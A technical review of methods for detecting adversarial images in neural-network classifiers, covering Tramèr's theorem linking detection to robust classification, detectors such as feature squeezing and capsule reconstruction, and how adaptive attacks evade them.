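1. Run the classifier to get a label.
2. Search the ball of radius ε/2 around the input for a point that the classifier labels differently.
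3. If there is such a point, reject the input. Otherwise return the label.

Suppose x is a clean input with true label y, and the classifier outputs y everywhere within ε/2 of x. The search around x finds no other label, so the detector accepts x and labels it correctly. Now suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε, to x̂, and the detector accepts x̂ with a wrong label ŷ. Then the classifier must output ŷ everywhere within ε/2 of x̂. The midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier would have to output both y and ŷ there, which is impossible. The detector therefore either rejects x̂ or labels it correctly.

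Tramèr states the theorem for any measure of distance, but the proof requires a midpoint between two inputs. A midpoint always exists under the l_2 and l_∞ norms but not always under the l_0 distance, since no image lies halfway between two images that differ in a single pixel.

Suppose a classifier labels every number below 5 on a number line as A and every number above 5 as B. A clean input lies at 0. Its true label is A and remains A however far the attacker moves the input. The detector searches within a distance of 4 from each input.

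| Input | Classifier's answer | Range searched | Detector's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | −4 to 4 | accepts, with the right label |
| 3 | A | −1 to 7 | rejects, although A is right |
| 8 | B | 4 to 12 | rejects |
| 9.5 | B | 5.5 to 13.5 | accepts, with the wrong label |

The theorem guarantees protection up to 8, twice the search radius. The attack at 9.5 succeeds because the input is so far past the boundary that all points within the search radius get the same wrong answer. A search radius of 4.9 would catch it, but a radius above 5 would make the detector reject the clean input too.

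### What the check costs

The search in step 2 is intractable for a large neural network. A defender could instead run an attack such as PGD on each input, but PGD can miss a differently labelled neighbour. The detector may then accept an altered image that a complete search would have rejected.

A detector can instead accept an input only if a certificate covers the whole ball. This keeps the theorem's guarantee, but because the proofs are conservative, the detector also rejects some inputs around which the answer is constant. Tramèr cites a classifier from 2020 with a certified accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at an l_∞ radius of 4/255. His theorem turns this classifier into a detector that protects 39% of test images at 8/255. A certified detector that Sheikholeslami and colleagues designed in 2021 protects 37% at that radius.

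Even a perfect search would lower accuracy on clean inputs. The detector would reject an unaltered input at 3 on the number line, although the classifier labels it correctly. The detector labels a clean input correctly only if the classifier is right and constant within the search radius, so its clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy at that radius. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 75.3% at 8/255. Adding a constancy check at that radius would protect the model up to 16/255, but it would then correctly label at most about 75% of unaltered images.

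An ordinary network has almost no robust accuracy at 8/255, so the check would reject nearly every clean image that the network classifies correctly. Most practical detectors work with ordinary networks, so they use a weaker test. They make a few mild changes to the input, such as blur or random noise, and measure how much the network's output changes. The output usually changes little for clean images, and the designers expect it to change more for attacked ones. Tramèr's proof does not cover these detectors, because a few altered copies may all miss a nearby input that the network classifies differently, so experiments are needed to show whether the detectors work.

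### Comparing an image with a simplified copy

Small perturbations often consist of fine detail that a classifier does not need. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, therefore compared the network's output on an image with its output on simplified copies. One copy has fewer brightness levels. In another, the median of a two-by-two block replaces each pixel, which removes isolated specks. For colour images they added a third copy, smoothed by averaging patches that look alike. The score for each copy is

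‖g(x) − g(x_squeezed)‖₁

where g gives the softmax values for all classes. If a network gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 on the original, but 0.2 and 0.8 on the copy, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The maximum is 2. The detector takes the highest score among the copies and rejects the image if it exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues set the threshold using clean images alone, so that at most 5% of them would exceed it, and tested the detector on separate images.

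| Images | Threshold | Successful attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 1.21 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

The thresholds show how much harder detection is with colour photographs. Simplifying a clean digit hardly changes the network's output, so a tiny shift is enough to flag an input. On CIFAR-10, simplifying some clean images changes the output so much that the detector can flag an input only when more than half of the total probability moves to other classes.

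These results are for attackers unaware of the detector and average over up to eleven attacks with very different detection rates. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught at least 98% of the images made with Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which look for very small perturbations. It caught only 21% of those made with the one-step method FGSM and 55% of those made with BIM, a close relative of PGD. Xu and colleagues suspected that FGSM and BIM images were detected less often because their perturbations are larger. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the BIM images were closer on average to the originals, in both l_2 and l_∞ distance, than the images from Carlini and Wagner's l_∞ attack.

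Feature squeezing did less well in later tests. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) tested it on ImageNet with a 5% false-alarm rate and an l_∞ limit of 0.03. Feature squeezing detected 67% of PGD images, but only 30% of images from an attack that used Carlini and Wagner's loss to push well past the boundary instead of stopping near it. It detected almost none of the images from attackers who knew about the detector, even with a 20% false-alarm rate and a limit of 0.1.

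### Measuring which way noise moves the scores

Random noise seldom restores an attacked image's original label, but Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) found in *The Odds are Odd* that it tends to raise the original class's logit relative to the wrong class's. They built a detector that measures this shift.

Suppose a network labels an attacked picture of a cat as "dog", with logits of 8 for "dog" and 5 for "cat". With noise added, the logits average 6.5 and 6. The label is still "dog", but the gap has narrowed from 3 to 0.5, a shift of 2.5 towards "cat". The detector compares this shift with those that noise causes in genuine dog pictures. If noise narrows the gap in those pictures by 0.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, then this shift is (2.5 − 0.4)/0.5 = 4.2 standard deviations above normal. The detector repeats the calculation for every alternative class and rejects the image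 if any result exceeds the threshold for that pair of classes.

On CIFAR-10, with PGD attacks at 8/255, the detector caught 99.1% of altered images for the most accurate of three networks and raised false alarms on 0.2% of clean ones. On ImageNet, at 2/255, it caught at least 99.6% for all five networks, with false-alarm rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. The shifts also indicate what the image originally showed. A second classifier trained on them raised the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on attacked images from 2.6% to 92.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images.

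Roth and colleagues found that attacked CIFAR-10 images were farther from the nearest boundary than clean ones, at an average l_2 distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27. Attacked images therefore don't return to their original class under a slight disturbance because they lie unusually close to the boundary. They propose that the wrong class occupies a narrow cone with the original class on most sides, so random noise tends to move an attacked image towards the original class. Around a clean image, noise has no consistent direction.

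When Roth and colleagues gave the attacker knowledge of the detector, the detection rate on the most accurate CIFAR-10 network fell to 71.4%, with 4.5% false alarms. This attacker averaged the gradient over 100 noisy copies of the image so that the network would keep giving the wrong label when noise was added. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), later researchers exposed flaws in the detector with an attack built for it, and blamed the common misconception that a detector that catches certain adversarial examples will catch all.

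### Images that are too stable

To withstand random noise, an attacked image has to lie deep inside the region of the wrong class. Yu and colleagues realized that this could be a clue in itself. On clean photographs, random noise rarely changes an ordinary network's answer, but a gradient attack usually does so within a few steps. Their detector therefore rejects an image in either of two cases:

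- Gaussian noise changes the softmax values too much.
- A gradient attack on the image needs too many steps to change its label.

The step-count detector rejects an input when there is no decision boundary nearby, which is the opposite of Tramèr's rule. The two rules are compatible because Tramèr's requires a classifier that is constant around clean inputs, while the step count relies on the fragility of ordinary networks. Robust training moves the boundary away from clean images, so it should make the step count less informative.

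Yu and colleagues tested the detector on ImageNet with a ResNet-101 network. At a 5% false-alarm rate and an l_∞ limit of 0.03, it detected at least 97.6% of the images made by attackers unaware of it. At a limit of 0.1, which often produces visible distortion, it detected 90% of PGD images and 57% of those made with Carlini and Wagner's loss.

They also tested an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to pass both tests at once. At this larger limit, with a false-alarm rate of 20% for each test, a PGD attacker taking small steps failed the noise test on 59% of images and the step-count test on 21%. With larger steps, the attacker failed the noise test on 7% and the step-count test on 72%. Passing one test made the other harder to pass, as Yu and colleagues had intended. But the combined detector caught only 49% of images in the worst case, while rejecting a fifth of clean photographs.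 It also took about five seconds to check each clean image, nearly all of it spent running attacks.

How well the method works depends heavily on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues' network tolerated only a tenth as much noise as the ImageNet network, and they advised using the detector only where both of their assumptions hold. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, later confirmed the need for caution. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random attacked image higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. On CIFAR-10 the detector's AUC was 58.6% for PGD and 53.6% for AutoAttack, even though neither attack took the detector into account. On ImageNet its AUC for PGD was 86.0%.

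Other detectors treat a nearby boundary as a sign of an attack. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) describes several, including "attack as defense", which attacks each input again, counts the steps until its label changes, and flags the input if the count is low. This is similar to the constancy check, but it uses an attack instead of the complete search. In an ordinary network, clean images also have boundaries nearby, so the detector has to learn which step counts are normal for them.

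Yu and colleagues' step-count test flags inputs that are too far from the decision boundary, while attack as defense flags inputs that are too close. Which test works depends on where the attack stops. An attack that minimizes the perturbation ends just past the boundary, so a second attack easily reverses it. PGD keeps increasing the loss until it runs out of steps, so its images can end up farther from the boundary than clean ones, as Roth and colleagues measured. An attacker can easily evade a detector that flags only one of these cases by producing the other.

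Morimoto and colleagues instead use the second attack to infer an image's original label after another detector has flagged it. They attack the image until its label changes and take the new label as the original one. A self-driving car needs this label because rejecting a picture of a stop sign does not determine whether the car should stop.

### Consistency between layers

A perturbation that is tiny in the pixels has to become large somewhere in the network to change the answer. To find where this happens, Yun and colleagues compared clean images with altered versions, for 12 combinations of dataset and network, and measured how much the difference grew from each layer to the next. In 87.5% of the attacked images, the growth between at least one pair of consecutive layers exceeded the normal limit for harmless changes such as cropping, flipping and noise. Harmless changes exceeded it in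 only 3.6% of cases. On average, a single step from one layer to the next accounted for 70% of an attack's total growth.

In practice, a detector receives only one image and cannot compare it with a clean version. Yun and colleagues therefore use two indirect measures, both fitted only to clean images.

- Recovery testing uses small auxiliary networks that reconstruct the features of earlier layers from those of the last. If the layers are inconsistent, the reconstruction fails. The score is high when the errors are large and concentrated in a few layers.
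- Logit-layer testing applies image transformations that the detector has learned, which disturb the intermediate features of clean images but leave the prediction almost unchanged. The score is high when the prediction moves a lot relative to the features.

The detector measures how many standard deviations each of the two scores is from what is normal for clean images, then squares both numbers and adds them. An image that is 2 standard deviations away on one score and 1 on the other gets a total of 5. Because the numbers are squared, an unusually low score also counts against an image.

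On CIFAR-10, the combined detector reached an AUC of 99.99% for AutoAttack and 95.95% for Square, an attack that uses queries instead of gradients. On ImageNet, it reached 99.99% for PGD and 91.2% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The detector's auxiliary parts have about 1.5 times as many parameters as the classifier. BEYOND, an earlier detector with similar scores, needs an external network almost 12 times the classifier's size.

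AUC covers every threshold, including those with too many false alarms to be useful. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the actual rate on new clean images was 5.6%. When the kind of images changed severely, the detector flagged too many clean ones, and Yun and colleagues had to reset the threshold on examples of the new kind to bring the rate back to around 5%. A user would have to notice such a change and collect clean examples before trusting the detector's alarms again.

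Attackers who knew about the detector did far better. In one test at 8/255, Yun and colleagues used PGD to cause a wrong answer and lower the detection score at the same time. At a 5% false alarm rate, the attack failed on only 21% to 23% of the images that were correctly classified before the attack, either because the classifier was still right or because the detector raised the alarm. When they used an adversarially trained classifier, the attack failed on about 93%.

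The 93% figure is not directly comparable to the 75% robust accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 classifier without a detector, because Yun and colleagues left out images that the classifier got wrong before the attack and counted every rejected attack as a success for the defence. They list stronger attacks on the detector as future work, and until someone tries them, the 93% is best treated as an upper limit.

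### Attacks that survive ordinary transformations

Recent detectors still rely on instability. The detector in *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System* (Long, Lin and Yang, 2024) erases a small share of the pixels, chosen with the network's gradient, and has another network fill them in. It repeats this several times and measures how far the image and its logits drift. Its reported AUC is 99.8% on MNIST, 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on CIFAR-100. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) flips, warps, blurs and compresses each image and records how often the label changes, along with other signs of instability. It has an AUC of 92.1% on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. However, the system also includes a network trained to recognize the same five kinds of attack used in the test, so that figure does not show how much instability contributes or how the system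 would handle an unfamiliar attack.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (January 2026) casts doubt on the assumption that attacked images are fragile. It applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to images that PGD had pushed towards a chosen wrong label, at an l_∞ radius of 16/255. The network had seen the same kinds of transformation during training. Afterwards, 95.1% of the attacked images still got the attacker's label, and 4.5% returned to the original one. A detector that transformed each image once in this way and raised an alarm if the label changed would miss about 95% of these attacks, even though the attacker had not tried to evade it. Checking more transformed copies of each image would catch more attacks but also cause more false alarms on clean images.

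The study also tested attacks designed not to fool other networks with the same architecture and training. These were as fragile as detector designers expect, with 85.7% returning to the original label and only 3.9% keeping the attacker's. The proposed explanation is that the two groups of images exploit different weaknesses. Ordinary PGD mostly adds faint patterns that help predict the target class in the training data. Training with flips and crops teaches a network to recognize such patterns when the image is flipped or shifted, so it still recognizes them when an attacker has added them. The images that fool only one network exploit accidental flaws in that network, and a slight shift of the image is enough to undo their effect.

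At small radii, a sizeable share of successful PGD images came from blind spots, while at larger radii most relied on predictive patterns. Detectors based on instability may therefore work best against the smallest perturbations, and results at one radius may not hold at another.

The 95% figure applies to label changes under transformations that the network was trained to withstand. Detectors that use blur or coarser brightness levels may still detect images that keep their label under flips and crops, because the network wasn't trained to withstand those changes. Roth and colleagues' detector may also detect them, because it can respond to a shift in the logits when the label stays the same. The finding matters more for systems such as AEGIS, which count label changes under flips and small warps. It doesn't affect Tramèr's theorem, which requires a search for the worst neighbour in the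 ball. An image may keep its label under every ordinary transformation and still have a differently labelled neighbour that only a deliberate search would find.

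## Can inputs that exploit excess invariance be flagged?

Some inputs that exploit excess invariance can probably be flagged, but researchers have hardly tested this. A constancy check looks for a nearby input that the model labels differently, but an excessively invariant model may give all nearby inputs the same label.

Suppose a model gives the same label to every point within a distance r of a clean input x, and the check searches for a different label within a distance s of each input it receives. An attacker replaces x with x′, which is at most r − s away from x. Every point within s of x′ is then within (r − s) + s = r of x, so the model gives it the same label as x. The check finds no other label and accepts x′, even if x′ now belongs to a different class.

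The certified MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues tested is constant to an l_∞ radius of 0.4 around at least 87% of the test images. With a search radius s of 0.1, a check would accept every alteration of those images up to 0.3, a size at which a person with an image editor could change what people saw in 13 of 50 digits. With s at 0.3, the check would be certain to miss only alterations up to 0.1. Whether it caught larger ones would depend on whether a point that the network labels differently lay within the search radius. But if s exceeds the distance from the unaltered image x to the decision boundary, the check rejects x itself. These results are consistent with Tramèr's theorem on doubling the protected radius, because the theorem assumes that the attacker's changes leave the true label alone.

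### Looking beyond the prediction

A detector for these inputs needs information that the model's answer does not depend on. For example, the classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white cannot distinguish a 1 from the same 1 with a grey 4 drawn over it. A detector that receives the rounded image cannot either, but one that receives the original pixels could flag an unusual number of greys.

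*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* comes closest to a direct test. Its attack moves an image at least a set l_2 distance from the original while keeping the network's label correct and its confidence near 100%. On CIFAR-10, the resulting images look like coloured noise. At distances of 12 and 16, five volunteers named the original object less than 10% of the time. These images are not strictly invariance-based adversarial examples, because they no longer show a recognisable object, rather than showing one from another class.

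Detectors that used the highest softmax value or an "energy" score from the logits flagged none of the images. A third detector measured how far the network's internal features were from those of ordinary training images. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms, it flagged all the images on a ResNet-18. But it also flagged every image at a distance of 1, where the volunteers still gave the right answer 88% of the time. The detector was therefore reacting to traces of the alteration rather than to the loss of the object. On a vision transformer, it caught at most half of the images. An attacker who added a small penalty for unusual features reduced detection on ResNet-18 from 100% to 0%, and the network kept its label almost every time.

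### Swapping the unused numbers of two images

The invertible network of Jacobsen and colleagues uses a few of its output numbers as logits, z_s, and leaves the rest, z_n, unused. The unused information is easy to inspect because running the network F backwards recovers the image exactly from its full output. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph and 1,000 classes, z_s would be 1,000 numbers and z_n the other 149,528.

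To find out what the ignored numbers contain, the team combined the logits of an image A with the unused numbers of an image B and ran the network backwards:

x_new = F⁻¹(z_s from A, z_n from B)

The new image has exactly A's logits, so the classifier gives it A's label with A's confidence, but to a person it looks mostly like B. The method worked on handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs. The ImageNet network had an error rate of 29.5%, about the same as a ResNet-18, so poor accuracy does not explain the result. An ordinary ResNet-152 had the same weakness. Because that network cannot be run backwards, the team adjusted one image step by step until its logits nearly matched those of another.

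A second classifier, trained only on the unused numbers, misclassified 0.34% of MNIST test digits, compared with 0.39% for the first, which uses the logits. This suggests a detector that rejects an image when the two classifiers disagree. On clean digits they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong, so the detector would wrongly reject at most 0.73%. On a swapped image, the first classifier uses A's logits and the second uses B's unused numbers. If A and B are different digits, the classifiers will disagree unless at least one of them misclassified the image its input came from. The detector would so catch about 99% of swaps between different digits.

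That estimate follows from the published error rates. Jacobsen and colleagues did not test such a detector. They used the second classifier for a training loss that removes class information from the unused numbers. The estimate is also optimistic, because a swap does not change the evidence that the second classifier uses. An attacker who knew about the second classifier, which is an ordinary neural network, could look for a small perturbation that fools it as well.

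### Rebuilding the image from its label

Another approach is to reconstruct the input as an image of the predicted class and compare the reconstruction with the input. If a model labels a picture of a 5 as "3", its best reconstruction of that picture as a 3 should match the original poorly.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, used this comparison as the classifier. Their system, ABS, has a separate image generator for each digit. Given an input, it searches each generator for the closest match, starting from 8,000 random attempts and refining the best one. Each class's score falls as the squared pixel distance between the match and the input grows, and as the generator's settings become more unusual. ABS chooses the class with the highest score.

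ABS also becomes less confident when no class fits the input well, because it adds a constant η to every class's likelihood before dividing by the total. For example, when η is 1 and nine of the ten classes have likelihoods near 0, a likelihood of 81 for the best class gives a confidence of 82/91, or 90%, while a likelihood of 1 gives only 2/11, or 18%. Starting from random noise, Schott and colleagues produced unrecognizable images that an ordinary network and the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues labelled with over 90% confidence. ABS did not assign high confidence to such images.

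Capsule networks do the comparison after classifying. A capsule is a group of numbers for one class. The size of the group's output indicates whether the class is present, and the individual numbers describe details such as slant. A second network redraws the image from the winning capsule. Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, rejected an input if the l_2 distance between it and the redrawn image was too large. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, tested this at a 5% false alarm rate against attackers who knew about the detector. The attackers alternated between steps that pushed the label towards a chosen class and steps that brought the input and its redrawn image closer together. The table gives the share of attempts that fooled the classifier and escaped detection. The ordinary network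 used the same kind of redrawing test.

| Images | Capsule network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 33.7% | 68.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 29.8% | 84.4% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 79.2% | 97.9% |

On images of house numbers, most attacks got past the detector. But many of the images that did had begun to look like the attacker's target class, and a detector is right to accept an image as a 0 if it convincingly looks like one.

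### Did attackers have to change what the image showed?

Schott and colleagues found that the smallest l_2 changes that fooled ABS often produced digits halfway between the old class and the new one, but they judged this only by their own inspection. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020) added two more tests to the capsule detector: the winning capsule must reconstruct the input better than any other capsule does, and the network must give that reconstruction the same label as the input. They then had five people label each of 1,500 house-number images, including attacks with an l_∞ limit of 16/255.

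When attackers had to work from a substitute network, people gave the attacker's chosen label to 69.7% of the images that fooled the classifier and escaped detection, compared with 14.3% for an ordinary network. These percentages may leave out images on which the five people disagreed. People chose the attacker's label less often when attackers had full access to the network. On CIFAR-10, the images that got through were hard to identify but did not reliably resemble the target class.

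All of these attacks are designed to change the model's answer. The results support the idea that redrawing depends on features people can see, but they don't measure how often redrawing would catch an image whose content has changed while the model's label has stayed the same. The closest evidence is discouraging. On the altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues at an l_∞ radius of 0.3, ABS's label matched the new label people gave only 14% of the time, and Binary-ABS's never did.

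Pixel distance probably explains much of this. Suppose a pixel is white (1) in the original digit and black (0) in the new one, and the attacker moves it by 0.3, to 0.7. A perfect drawing of the original digit is off by 0.3 at that pixel, compared with 0.7 for a perfect drawing of the new digit. The same holds for a black pixel raised to 0.3. For any alteration below 0.5, the old digit is the closer match, even if people see the new one. A detector could still flag the image if the remaining error of 0.3 per pixel exceeded its threshold. Tramèr and colleagues reported only the models' labels, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

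### Why photographs are harder

ABS reached only 54% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images in a preliminary experiment. Qin and colleagues warn in their first study that a capsule for one object is unlikely to reconstruct a whole ImageNet scene, most of which may be background.

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, found a more basic problem. They trained models that calculate how probable an image is for each class, and rejected images with a low probability. They then tested the models on gradual blends between pairs of real images from different classes. On MNIST, the model accepted every blend for only 0.5% of pairs. On CIFAR-10, it accepted every blend for all 1,179 pairs, and on average gave the blends a slightly higher probability than real photographs.

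The model also did not give unusually low probabilities to photographs paired with the wrong label. A model can prefer the right one of ten classes with 99.999% confidence if the logarithm of the image's probability is only about 14 higher under that class than under each of the others. For a whole image, these logarithms run into the thousands and vary far more than that from one photograph to the next. The probability of a dog picture under the label "cat" therefore falls well within the normal range for cats. This problem directly affects invariance-based examples, which are genuine-looking pictures with the wrong label.

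Fetaya and colleagues traced the difficulty to variation unrelated to the class. When they placed MNIST digits on backgrounds from CIFAR-10 photographs, the model still classified 98% of the images correctly, but it accepted blends as the CIFAR-10 model had. They also proved that a nearly perfect model of this kind can be vulnerable to undetectable attacks on about half of its inputs. In high dimensions, a region that contains almost none of the data can still be within a small distance of half of it, and the model may misclassify inputs there with high confidence.

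Image generators have improved greatly since then. Diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, can also serve as classifiers. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) cites evidence that such classifiers make errors similar to people's and resist adversarial attacks, but it uses diffusion models only during training so that they don't have to run on every input. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) found that classifiers built from generators cope better when test images differ from the training data. This is encouraging because relying on a few convenient features, or shortcuts, is one cause of excess invariance. However, the paper also describes the computation needed to run the diffusion versions as "impractically high".

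Claims that diffusion models are robust also need care. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the robust accuracy of systems that use these models to clean images before classification fell to 16.8% once testers controlled for the systems' randomness. Detection is a different use of the models, but the same randomness could make a detector look better than it is. None of the three papers reports a test on images whose true label has changed while the model's answer has not.

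### Comparing a robust model with an ordinary one

A simpler detector would run two existing models and reject any input on which they disagree. Published results for altered digits give a lower limit on how many this would catch. In the study by Tramèr and colleagues, people gave a new label to 21 digits altered at an l_∞ radius of 0.3. The undefended network gave the same new label for 33% of them, or seven digits, and the PGD-trained network for none, so the two must have disagreed on those seven. Both were wrong on the other 14, and may or may not have given the same wrong answer.

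Subtracting one model's agreement with people from the other's gives a minimum for each kind of alteration:

| Alteration | Undefended network agrees with people | Robust model agrees with people | Minimum disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞ at 0.3 (21 digits) | 33% | 0% (l_∞ PGD) | 33% |
| l_∞ at 0.4 (37 digits) | 51% | 8% (Binary-ABS) | 43% |
| l_0 (55 digits) | 80% | 38% (l_0 Sparse) | 42% |

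False alarms would be rare, since all of these models classify about 99% of clean digits correctly, so any two can disagree on at most about 2%.

The last column is inferred from published figures, not measured by testing a detector, and it is fragile. With only 21 digits, a rate of 33% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 57%. The column also depends on the choice of undefended network. The network in the 2019 workshop version of the study agreed with people on none of the altered digits at 0.3, which would reduce the guaranteed minimum to zero.

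Other evidence suggests that different networks are often insensitive to different changes. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* found that other networks and people only partly shared the invariances of a robust ResNet-50. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, a second network kept the original label for about half of the most heavily altered CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, it kept the label for about a tenth of the moderately altered images and none of the most heavily altered ones. Comparing the two networks' labels would have flagged the rest of these images in both datasets. On MNIST, however, the second network kept the label for 98% of the altered images, so the comparison would have flagged only 2%.

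An alarm triggered by disagreement between the undefended and robust networks would not show which one was right. The two also disagree on ordinary adversarial examples, which the undefended network misclassifies and the robust one classifies correctly. When the true label has changed, the undefended network is more likely to be right. The system could therefore reject the input but could not safely choose between the two labels.

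An attacker who knows about both models can easily evade the comparison. After redrawing a 3 as a 5, the attacker adds a small perturbation that makes the undefended network classify the image as a 3 again. The robust model already classifies it as a 3, and the perturbation is unlikely to change that. Schott and colleagues found that an l_∞ perturbation of 0.08 was enough to fool an ordinary MNIST network on half of the test digits.

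## Does a detector add robustness, and how have detectors fared?

A detector can reject an attacked image instead of labelling it correctly, but Tramèr proved that this advantage is limited. Any detector that withstands changes of up to ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2 and never rejects anything, although the classifier may be extremely slow. Researchers have claimed far more robustness for many published detectors than this theorem makes plausible, and most of the detectors that others re-examined failed against attacks designed to evade them.

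### Counting rejections as errors

A system that rejected every input would never accept an attack, so a fair score has to penalise needless rejections. Tramèr writes ⊥ for a rejection (in the definition of the oracle, the same symbol marked inputs with no sensible label). The robust risk with detection of a detector f is then

R(f) = E[ max over d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1{f(x) ≠ y or f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥}} ]

Here x is a clean input with label y, x̂ is an altered version of it, and d is the distance between them. An example counts as an error if the detector rejects or mislabels the clean input, or if it accepts any altered version with a wrong label. Rejecting an altered version does not count as an error. Suppose a detector rejects 5 of 100 clean images and mislabels another 4, and an attacker can get a wrong label accepted for 20 of the others. The risk is 29%, and the robust accuracy with detection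 is 71%.

Like the ordinary robust error, this formula assumes that y stays correct throughout the ball. If someone redraws a 3 as a 5 within the ball, a detector that labels the image "5" makes an error by this definition, while one that rejects the image does not.

### How a detector becomes a classifier

Tramèr's Theorem 4 builds the classifier from the detector. For each input x̂, the classifier works as follows.

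1. Run the detector. If it accepts x̂, return its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search the ball of radius ε/2 around x̂ for an input that it accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If the ball contains no such input, return a random class.

To prove that this works, take a clean input x with label y on which the detector is robust at ε, and let an attacker move x by at most ε/2, to x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the label must be y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search will find an accepted input within ε/2 of x̂, because x itself is one. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x, so the detector must label it y. The classifier therefore returns y in both cases.

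Suppose inputs lie on a number line, with a clean input of class A at 0 and one of class B at 10. A detector labels inputs below 2 as A, labels inputs above 8 as B, and rejects everything from 2 to 8. It is robust at distance 8, since an attacker who starts from 0 has to go past 8 to get the label B. If the attacker moves the input from 0 to 4, the detector rejects it. A classifier built from the detector then searches all inputs within distance 4, from 0 to 8. The only label the detector gives in that range is A, so the classifier outputs A. At 5, the search runs from 1 to 9 and finds both labels, so the classifier's guarantee holds only up to distance 4, half the detector's radius.

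The classifier is at least as accurate on clean inputs as the detector, because it copies every label the detector gives. The reverse conversion, which uses a constancy check to turn a robust classifier into a detector, lowers clean accuracy. Theorem 4 requires only the triangle inequality, not a midpoint between two inputs, so it covers l_0 distances. It doesn't cover attacks that paste a patch onto an image, because the usual measure of a patch's size violates the triangle inequality.

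Coding theory has a similar result. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. The receiver can detect any one or two errors, because it takes three to turn one codeword into the other. A receiver who gets 011 therefore knows that something went wrong. To correct the message, the receiver picks the nearer codeword, 111, which is right only if a single error occurred. In general, a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. In Tramèr's proof, clean inputs correspond to codewords and adversarial perturbations to transmission errors.

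Known limits on classifiers carry over to detectors as well. If no classifier for some task can combine a certain clean accuracy with a certain robust accuracy at ε, then no detector can do so at 2ε. (Tramèr's paper gives the radius as ε/2 here, but the theorem yields 2ε.)

### What a claim about detection implies

Suppose a paper reports a detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l_∞ radius of 8/255. By Theorem 4, one could use it to build a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. When Tramèr was writing in 2022, the best classifier trained without extra real images reached about 79% at that radius, so the detection claim implied a large improvement in robust classification, of about 11 percentage points.

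The same claim would be less surprising now. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has 75.3% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images. Its robust accuracy at 4/255 must lie between those figures, because an attacker with a smaller budget can do no more than one with a larger budget. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 would still imply a classifier whose robust accuracy at 4/255 is near the top of that range.

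Tramèr applied this reasoning to 14 published detectors. Few of their designers had reported robust accuracy with detection, so he estimated it by subtracting the reported rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary classifier errors from 100%. For example, Raghuram and colleagues (2021) reported a CIFAR-10 detector with 20% false alarms and 19% missed attacks, on a classifier with 5% ordinary errors. These add up to 44%, so robust accuracy with detection would be at least 56%. The next table shows this comparison and five others, including those for detectors by Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) and Miller and colleagues (2019).

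| Detector | Images and size of attack | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, l_2 of 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, l_2 of 4 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, l_∞ of 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, l_∞ of 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
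| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet, l_2 of 1 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet, l_∞ of 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

The robustness claimed for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any then known. Tramèr describes all 12 as far beyond the state of the art, but that exaggerates the result of Yu and colleagues, whose lead is 2 points. Their claimed figure is low because they tested their detector against an attacker who knew about it. Most of the other designers tested only fixed attacks and treated the result as if it held for all attacks.

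Raghuram and colleagues' claim of robustness on MNIST was impossible for a simpler reason. They allowed l_2 changes of up to 8.9, which Tramèr points out is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes this large can often replace a 3 with a real 5. A detector could then count as robust only by rejecting the 5, which is a normal image, or by labeling it a 3.

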